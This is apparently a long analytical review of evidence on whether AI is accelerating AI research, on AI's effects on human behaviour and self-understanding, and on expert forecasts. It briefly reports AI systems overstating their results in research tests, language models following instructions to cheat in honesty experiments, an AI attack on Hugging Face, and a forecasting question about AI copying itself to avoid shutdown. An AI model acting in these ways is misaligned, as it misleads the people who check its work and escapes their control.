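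Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers go faster. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the missing passages include METR's reasons for attributing the speedup to AI. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

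METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the analysis. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague reviewed that member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. These are reasons for some caution, but there is little sign that Anthropic was trying to make its progress look faster than it was. In August it had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

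Anthropic's own safety rules treat a doubling of the pace as a warning sign if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed this early-warning threshold by then.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

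In a note added in November 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggested a simpler cause, which is that Anthropic may only have benefited later than OpenAI from training models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started this training. Nobody attributed that to AI doing research, because AI agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025.

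This fits the timing well, and METR thought that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. If the pace then stayed about the same for a year, METR's account is right only if those causes faded while AI's contribution grew to replace theirs. That could have happened, since a new training method often brings its largest gains early. It would still be a rather convenient coincidence, and the material Anthropic removed includes the evidence that might settle the matter.

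Mowshowitz also considers the possibility of a single jump. Looking only at Anthropic's released models, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was unusually good and that progress before and after it was no faster than usual. The unreleased models make this much less likely because they continue the steeper line. Including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They are weaker evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, which also predicts a steeper line.

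### What a doubled pace would require

If AI really did double Anthropic's pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra's reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from the computing power they use for experiments. If the two matter equally, output goes up with the square root of the work. Doubling it takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
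3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so after some months the work has to be worth perhaps ten times what people could do alone.

The first step agrees fairly well with Genewein and colleagues' figures for AI progress in general, in which hardware and spending together multiply effective compute by 3.75 a year and better algorithms multiply it by 3. At those rates, effective compute grows about 127-fold in two years. To reach that in one year, with hardware and spending still contributing a factor of 3.75, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of about 34, equal to 3.2 years of progress at their earlier rate.

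Cotra's answer is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, but this is weak confirmation because people are bad at judging such speed-ups. The second step also assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic estimate were right, and extra researchers achieved nothing without extra experiments, AI labour alone could not have doubled the pace. If METR's conclusion is correct, it is therefore evidence against a strict computing bottleneck, at least so far, though AI may instead have helped researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

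### Time horizons

METR's best-known measurements are of what AI can do, not how fast research is going. They estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* in March 2026 that the time horizon had doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and its successor, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve.

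The twelve-hour estimate had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. The model could already do nearly all the tasks in the set.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. A model could therefore go from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Rapid doubling of the time horizon may only mean that models were in a range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

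*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human times instead. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than average by as much as people ordinarily differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A twelve-hour horizon might then be five hours or 28. The growth rate is easier to trust than any single horizon, unless METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

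In November, METR tried to fix some of these problems with longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities were still growing exponentially but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

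Designing a good test is a normal part of AI research, so this failure counts against the idea that AI is close to taking over the whole job. Kapoor said it did not surprise him, and it is what one would expect from his and Narayanan's view. Steady doubling of the time horizon does not show a loop either, because a loop should eventually make the doublings come faster. Even if they did, someone would still have to rule out the easy stretches that Fithian found as the cause.

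### Tests of whether AI can do research alone

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a new training method. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They chose a recently published method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and gave the problem to models that had never seen the paper. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

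The models' reports also overstated their results, which is a serious fault in research because someone has to redo the work to check it. Two newer models scored higher, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent methods.

This is a good test, because it has a measurable result and nobody could have told the models the answer. But it covers only one invention and compares the models with a published success. Most ideas for new training methods fail, so a typical researcher given the same problem and budget might not have matched the paper either.

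In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested a wider range of skills on an even smaller sample. They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

These failures are consistent with METR's estimate for Anthropic. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas with AI. AI can speed up research a great deal in this way while people still supply most of the ideas. But the failures suggest that El Louadi's remark about where new designs come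 from was still mostly true a year later.

### Naam and Patel

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026) made the sceptical case on Noah Smith's blog in September. Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer, predicted the steep fall in the price of solar power well before most people expected it.

Naam's claim that AI can automate only short pieces of research is about present abilities and is the weaker part of his case. AI completed research tasks lasting days at OpenAI that same month, and the length of the tasks it can complete has been growing for years. His other claim, that each advance needs far more computing power and money than the last, would apply even to a perfect AI researcher, which would still need chips for its experiments.

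In November Dwarkesh Patel replied that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved quickly because developers could check its answers and let it practise thousands of times. AI research also has measurable results, such as whether a new method raises a model's score, so Patel expects practice to work there too.

The comparison with mathematics is a good answer to the claim that AI research requires a kind of insight machines cannot acquire, but it understates the time and computing power that experiments need. A computer that can check a proof in a minute can check a thousand in under 17 hours. If testing a new training method takes a day, a thousand tests take almost three years, or a thousand times as many chips to finish in a day. And unlike a correct proof, which stays correct, a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

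How far Patel is right therefore depends on how much AI can learn from small, cheap experiments. Some parts of AI research, such as making existing programs run faster, are very like mathematics in this respect. Choosing what to put into a three-month training run is much less like it. Naam's argument is strongest for decisions of that kind, which METR's new tests also found models handle worst.

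### Faster progress at a rising cost

El Louadi and Naam both treat rising costs as evidence against an intelligence explosion. But progress can still speed up if research effort grows faster than the cost of each step.

Suppose that each step of progress takes 100 units of effort at first, and that the effort needed per step doubles after every ten steps. For simplicity, the effort needed per step changes only at the end of each year. Effort includes work by both people and AI.

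| Year | Research effort | Cost of each step | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 3, if effort stays the same | 4,000 | 800 | 5 |
| 3, if effort grows fourfold | 16,000 | 800 | 20 |
| 3, if effort grows eightfold | 32,000 | 800 | 40 |

In the second year, the pace doubles even though each step takes twice as much effort. Under El Louadi's test, this would be evidence against self-improvement, even if AI had supplied all the extra effort.

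The third year shows why a doubled pace might not last. Before AI began to help, the company could take ten steps a year by doubling its effort annually. To keep taking twenty, it must quadruple its effort every year. If AI stopped improving as a researcher and effort went back to doubling each year, the company would fall back to ten steps. Cotra makes the same point about Anthropic, which cannot hire people much faster than it used to and so needs an ever larger contribution from AI to maintain its new rate.

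Whether research effort can keep growing depends on how a company increases it. A company can buy more chips without any feedback loop, but buying ten times as many every year will become impossible fairly soon. If better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, as in the growth equation, the progress itself produces the extra effort. Naam's case against an explosion is much stronger if companies have to buy most of the effort. Spending figures alone are not enough to determine whether they do, because a company whose AI was improving itself would also have strong reason to buy more chips.

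### What a loop would look like in the data

METR mainly compares two periods, which can show that the pace changed but not that it is still rising. Nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's progress as roughly a straight line before late 2025 and a steeper straight line afterwards, as far as the sparse data show. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would make the second line curve upwards.

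There are hints that AI's contribution is growing. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, and they also ran their model on the assumption that the figure had been only 1.2 in May. If AI's contribution grew that much in six months, it would look like the start of a feedback loop. But both numbers depend on judging how much of the acceleration AI caused, which is the least certain part of METR's assessment.

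An experiment that held staff and computing power fixed, like the one that would test Chalmers's proportionality thesis, would be more convincing. A company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams using its newest model and teams using the previous one, and see whether the newer model's advantage grew with each generation.

Companies are unlikely to volunteer such results. Chan and colleagues want governments to place auditors inside companies and require reports on how much research AI does, how fast models improve, how companies divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in important decisions. OpenAI has begun to publish some information of this kind in *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks how much the company's staff use AI agents, how many experiments they run, and how the company's models score on its own version of the capabilities index.

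Scores will become less useful as models approach the top of the available tests, which METR says is already happening at Anthropic. The dates when a company's own staff get access to models would remain informative, because staff can start using a model to develop its successor then, even if the public gets it months later or never. Brinsa points out that METR could place unreleased models on its timeline because Anthropic had supplied these dates.

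## How AI has changed human action and self-understanding, 2022 to 2026

Hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. According to the middle position, AI has already changed what people do and how they see themselves. Changes in what people do are much easier to test for, because researchers can count words or mark exams. To find out whether people see themselves differently, researchers mostly have to ask them.

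### Mirrors and bureaucracies

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, compares AI systems to mirrors in *The AI Mirror* (2024). In her view, a language model's output reflects what people have already written and does not come from a second mind. She worries that people will use these reflections to decide what happens next. By 2018, for example, Amazon had abandoned an experimental program for rating job applicants because the program had learned from ten years of mostly male CVs to mark down any that contained the word "women's". Vallor adopts the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that people must keep making themselves, and she thinks a machine that extends past patterns cannot do this for them.

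Comparing AI to a mirror works better for values than for abilities, because AI has found mathematical constructions that nobody had seen before, and a mirror can only show what has been in front of it.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to think of them as intelligent agents. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a government form reduces a complicated life to a few categories. Both lose much detail, but they let people coordinate on a scale that would otherwise be impossible. A language model similarly condenses a vast amount of writing.

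Floridi disagrees with them about agency. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a problem for their view, because the libraries they compare AI to don't attack anything. The comparison with bureaucracies fits the attack better, since a bureaucracy can evict a family without anyone in it having decided that the family should be homeless.

### What people write and say

Dmitry Kobak and colleagues studied about 15 million abstracts of biomedical papers published between 2010 and 2024, comparing each word's frequency in 2024 with the frequency expected from earlier trends. "Delves" appeared more than 25 times as often as expected. The words that became unusually common in 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that affect only style, whereas those that spread during the Covid pandemic were mainly nouns for new subjects. From the number of extra abstracts containing such style words, they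 estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

This is strong evidence that scientists use AI to write, but a scientist who pastes in a paragraph from ChatGPT may talk as before. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development therefore examined speech in about 280,000 academic YouTube videos. In the 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers used some words typical of ChatGPT's writing, including "delve" and "meticulous", up to 51% more often than in the previous three years. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with ChatGPT's help.

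Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek at Florida State University avoided most of this problem by studying 22 million words from unscripted podcasts about science and technology. Words that AI favours became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no clear trend. The researchers could not rule out that these words were becoming fashionable anyway. The change is also small, since the words are so rare that few listeners would notice a 50% increase.

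### What happens when people delegate

The best evidence about learning comes from a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17% lower than them in a later exam taken without AI. Another group practised with a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. They did even better in practice, and did no worse in the exam than students who had practised without AI. The harm therefore came from how the students used AI, and a fairly simple change to the software prevented most of it.

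Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among programmers in a January 2026 study for Anthropic. Those who learned a new programming library with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz about it, compared with 67% for those who worked without help. The study had only 52 participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

In 2025 an even smaller study, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, attracted far more attention. It recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays, 18 of them with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions than the others, and 15 of them could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. Because each group had only 18 people, the results justify a larger study but are not evidence that AI damages brains.

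Experienced professionals may lose skills too. At four Polish clinics, doctors used to having AI help with colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28% before the clinics introduced AI. The study covered 1,443 patients but only 19 doctors, and it was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics may explain the drop. AI can also help while it is available. *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (Bjerre, 2026) cites a randomised trial with 70 clinicians in which a second opinion from AI raised diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82%.

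Delegation can affect honesty as well as skill. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported the number themselves, and others told a machine how to report it for them.

| Who reported the roll | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
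| A machine following the participant's rules | About 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal the participant set, from "accuracy" to "profit" | 12–16% |

People who would not lie themselves were willing to turn a dial towards "profit" and let the machine work out how to make it. Language models were also more willing than human assistants to follow explicit instructions to cheat. These findings are probably the best evidence that machines without understanding can change how people act. They are also rather worrying, because people usually give AI agents a goal instead of detailed rules.

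### Attachment to chatbots

Most early research on chatbot companions compared people who used them a lot with people who did not. Such comparisons cannot show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and MIT, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Because participants chose how much to use it, this finding does not establish that heavy use caused the loneliness or dependence.

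In trials with 3,532 people, published in December 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues adjusted a language model's internal workings to vary its friendliness, from coolly practical to openly seeking a relationship. They randomly assigned people to different settings, some of them for a month. People at first enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions more, but the enjoyment faded while their attachment grew, and they became more interested in having AI companions in future. A month of regular conversation brought no measurable benefit to their mental or social health.

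The participants who talked to the relationship-seeking versions also came to see AI as more like a friend and less like a tool. This changes how people understand machines, though not necessarily how they understand themselves. The effects may differ for people who go looking for a companion.

Experiments on self-understanding are rare. In 2023 the Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people who had just read an article about advances in AI were more likely to say that a personality or moral sense is essential to being human. They put less emphasis on abilities that machines share, such as calculation. The children Turkle studied had reacted to electronic toys in much the same way forty years earlier. The experiment measured opinions shortly after the reading, so the effect may not have lasted.

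### Mathematicians and the purpose of a proof

In mathematics, AI has become very good at the work that gives the profession its prestige. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, responded in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

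Famous mathematical problems usually went unsolved until somebody had a new idea, so a solution used to be a reliable sign of insight. Other mathematicians then spent years explaining the idea and simplifying it enough for a textbook, and students learned mathematics by attempting problems that suited them. A machine can produce a solution without any of this, so the medallists feared that solutions would arrive faster than people could absorb them. They also feared that companies in a hurry would fail to credit the earlier work they had used.

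The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ten weeks later illustrates their point. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced the proof in four pages and published a formal version of 17 million lines of code. Software can check the code, but nobody will learn much by reading it.

More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, but Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, did not. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) distinguishes mathematicians who solve problems mainly in order to understand from those who seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He is of the second kind and did not want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. He agrees that there is a crisis. His own group studied how people prove theorems in order to get computers to do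 it, and language models have removed one of the group's main reasons for existing.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two more replies. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but blames the profession. For decades, universities have judged mathematicians by the number of papers they publish, so he finds it strange to complain when machines produce papers extremely efficiently. This is a good criticism, and it suggests that the declaration's central claim expresses a hope about mathematics more than it describes the field.

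Mathematicians have begun to change how they work. Students at the California Institute of Technology obtained $1 million in computing credits from Anthropic for a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to work on open problems. Thousands of people signed a letter against it. Konstantin Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, that the two sides agreed on a different contest, planned for mid-November, in which teams would look for clearer proofs of known results. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch 2026) proposes that departments hire people based on talks, discussion and oral examinations, because papers alone no longer show what a person can do.

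The change in how mathematicians see themselves has been more painful. In October the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said that OpenAI's release of about 700 AI-generated papers had "annihilated" his area of research (International Business Times UK, *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research*, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes grief and anger, and quotes a prediction that without adaptation there will be "no more math in 50 years". Floridi's fourth revolution is about this kind of loss of position. But these opinions come from people who chose to speak publicly, many of them famous for solving hard problems, and mathematicians with less to lose may feel differently.

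### Who counts as an author

Mathematicians who use AI must decide how much of that use to disclose. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals should require detailed statements of how authors used AI, and he begins with his own. He used a model to check facts and recall words whose definitions he knew, but wrote the text himself. Someone else might use the label "AI-assisted", which could also describe his paper, for a proof that came entirely from a machine.

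Most publishers do not accept AI as an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, argues that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work (Computational Complexity, *Authorship in the AI Age*, 2026). The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, also reserves authorship for people. AI companies follow no common rule; OpenAI signs papers with its own name, and Anthropic has listed its model Claude as the author.

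Some mathematicians refused to sign the Leiden Declaration because they think a system that generates a valid proof can deserve the credit. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* replies that reserving authorship for people is a political statement, not a deduction from a universal concept of the author. This seems right, and it makes the rule easier to defend. Bjerre defines an author as the person who can answer for a text, which gives a practical reason for the rule. Proof-checking software can verify a theorem, but somebody still has to answer for whether the paper credits other people's ideas.

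The dispute is evidence that AI has changed both human action and self-understanding. Mathematicians have had to decide what they want credit for, which they rarely had to do when only people could write proofs.

### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of AI companies had a similar argument about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Their usual example is driving. If self-driving cars are clearly safer, these employees see little reason for people to keep driving.

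Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

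Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often desirable to let AI complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report.

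The distinction between governing and completing tasks applies well to developing cancer drugs. It applies less clearly to the economy Amodei imagined in 2024, in which AI would decide who gets what, because such decisions are a large part of governing. He presented that economy only as one possibility and suggested that the AI's judgements might derive from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

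His complaint about his rivals is fair, since OpenAI and Meta also sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the executives may disagree less than they appear to. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. That could happen without anyone choosing to let AI govern, if people handed over one task after another, each for sensible reasons. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September, so at least one company has already handed over part of its work.

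### Whether earlier media did the same

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the Egyptian king Thamus warns that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks instead of their own memories. Bjerre thinks today's critics of AI repeat Thamus's mistake. People did lose something when they took up writing, but it also let them carry on an argument across centuries.

Most of the changes since 2022 have precedents. Radio and television spread new words long before ChatGPT did. In 1956 the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described viewers who felt they knew the performers on television. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy when she talked to ELIZA. Nguyen points out that finding longitude was once a great scientific problem, and that few people are sorry that satellites now solve it. *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans 2026) compares the mathematicians' loss with the end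 of browsing in libraries, where people used to find better books beside the ones they had come for.

The objection is strongest against the evidence about language, which AI has so far changed less than television probably did. It is weaker against the evidence about delegation, because a book stores somebody's thoughts but still leaves the reader to do the thinking, whereas the Turkish students could get finished answers and the people in Köbis's experiments could have a machine lie for them. The evidence about attachment falls in between. Unlike television presenters, chatbots reply to each user, and some adjust their replies to keep that user talking, but the measured effects of those chatbots are still modest.

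Comparing AI with writing, as Farrell and colleagues also do, is a poor way to show that AI is unimportant, because writing made laws, empires and science possible. The objection does count against calling the change in how people see themselves a "revolution", since the evidence, apart from one shaken profession, consists mainly of short experiments and surveys. But four years is a short time for such a change. Most people still believed that the sun went round the earth for several generations after Copernicus published his theory in 1543.

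## Why informed people disagree

AI researchers are divided about whether to expect an intelligence explosion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research. A randomly chosen group of 299 considered an argument much like Good's, which said that if AI does nearly all research and development, technology will improve faster, including AI itself, and within five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". The median respondent put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 41–60%, the same answer as in 2016 and 2022.

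This is weaker support for an explosion than it sounds, because the argument is only about what *could* happen, and only after AI has taken over nearly all research. Other questions were about what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of that point and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chances of AI becoming vastly better than people at everything were 10% and 60% over the same periods. The typical researcher therefore took an explosion seriously but expected something slower.

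The wording of the questions greatly affected the answers. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* by 2047, but the same chance of being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except as an effect of the wording. Only 15% of the people invited took part. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues reported in the journal version of the paper that most groups had responded at similar rates, which makes a badly skewed sample less likely. People who find the subject exciting or frightening may still have been more willing to answer.

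The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI 2025) surveyed 475 people, of whom two-thirds worked mainly in universities and about a fifth in company research. About 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could give that answer and still expect a new approach next year, though people often quote the result as evidence that AGI is far away.

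*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the newest large panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. AGI here meant an AI on sale that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and, from the experts' lower estimate, 20% by 2039. Because the definition covers lawyers and accountants as well as programmers, a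 panellist could expect AI to automate AI research much sooner.

Opinion has been moving towards the singularitarians. The share of experts who thought the most likely outcome for 2040 was a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53% in nine months. Researchers may also have become more worried. In 2023 about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and slightly more said the same of faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. The two surveys used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

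### Scoring both sides

Expert opinion on AI deserves less weight because many experts have greatly underestimated what AI would be able to do. Williams notes that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. Enthusiasts have a poor record too, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists some of their best-known failures.

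| Forecast | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | It happened in July 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, 2024 | It happened in 2026 |
| The best score on a hard programming test reaches 33% by the end of 2030 | Median panel expert, late 2025 | A model reached it soon after the survey closed |
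| AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | It did not |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | It did not |
| AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | It was not |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss |

One surprise does not prove that a forecaster is bad. Someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen. But the superforecasters erred in the same direction elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that they and the experts also underestimated progress on three other tests. The programming result is less impressive than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems,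 so a score of 33% meant solving five.

AI Forecast Ledger collects the most prominent predictions, and only five of its eleven had come due by September 2026. One of those five came true, which is weak evidence about enthusiasts in general. The misses are still informative. Hinton was wrong mainly about how soon hospitals could do without radiologists, a kind of mistake Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Amodei's forecast about code had come true at his own company by September 2026, but not across the industry.

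Todd scored several groups' forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few to foresee AI's progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

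Forecasters also underestimated sales. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or national output by then. Enthusiasts therefore have the better record on AI's capabilities and sales, but not yet on its economic effects.

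### Eight weeks of argument

The two sides may disagree because they have never listened to each other properly. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related subjects. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by members of the effective altruism movement.

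The participants read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts had hardly changed.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
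| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics contributed little even to the fall from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to the danger after GPT-4's release.

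The third row of the table is the most surprising, because the sceptics were as sure as the concerned group that "powerful AI" would arrive. The term meant AI that outperforms people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to go far beyond human ability soon afterwards, and thought it more likely than the sceptics did that AI would develop goals that could lead to human extinction. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very capable machine, and they were more confident that society would respond.

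Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Resolving a crux usually changes people's estimates only slightly because a surprising answer is, by definition, unlikely. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a very reassuring test result, which would lower their estimate to 6.2%. The other 80% of the time, they would raise it only to 29.7%. In the study, a question like this counted as fairly informative, yet it would usually leave the person close to their original estimate.

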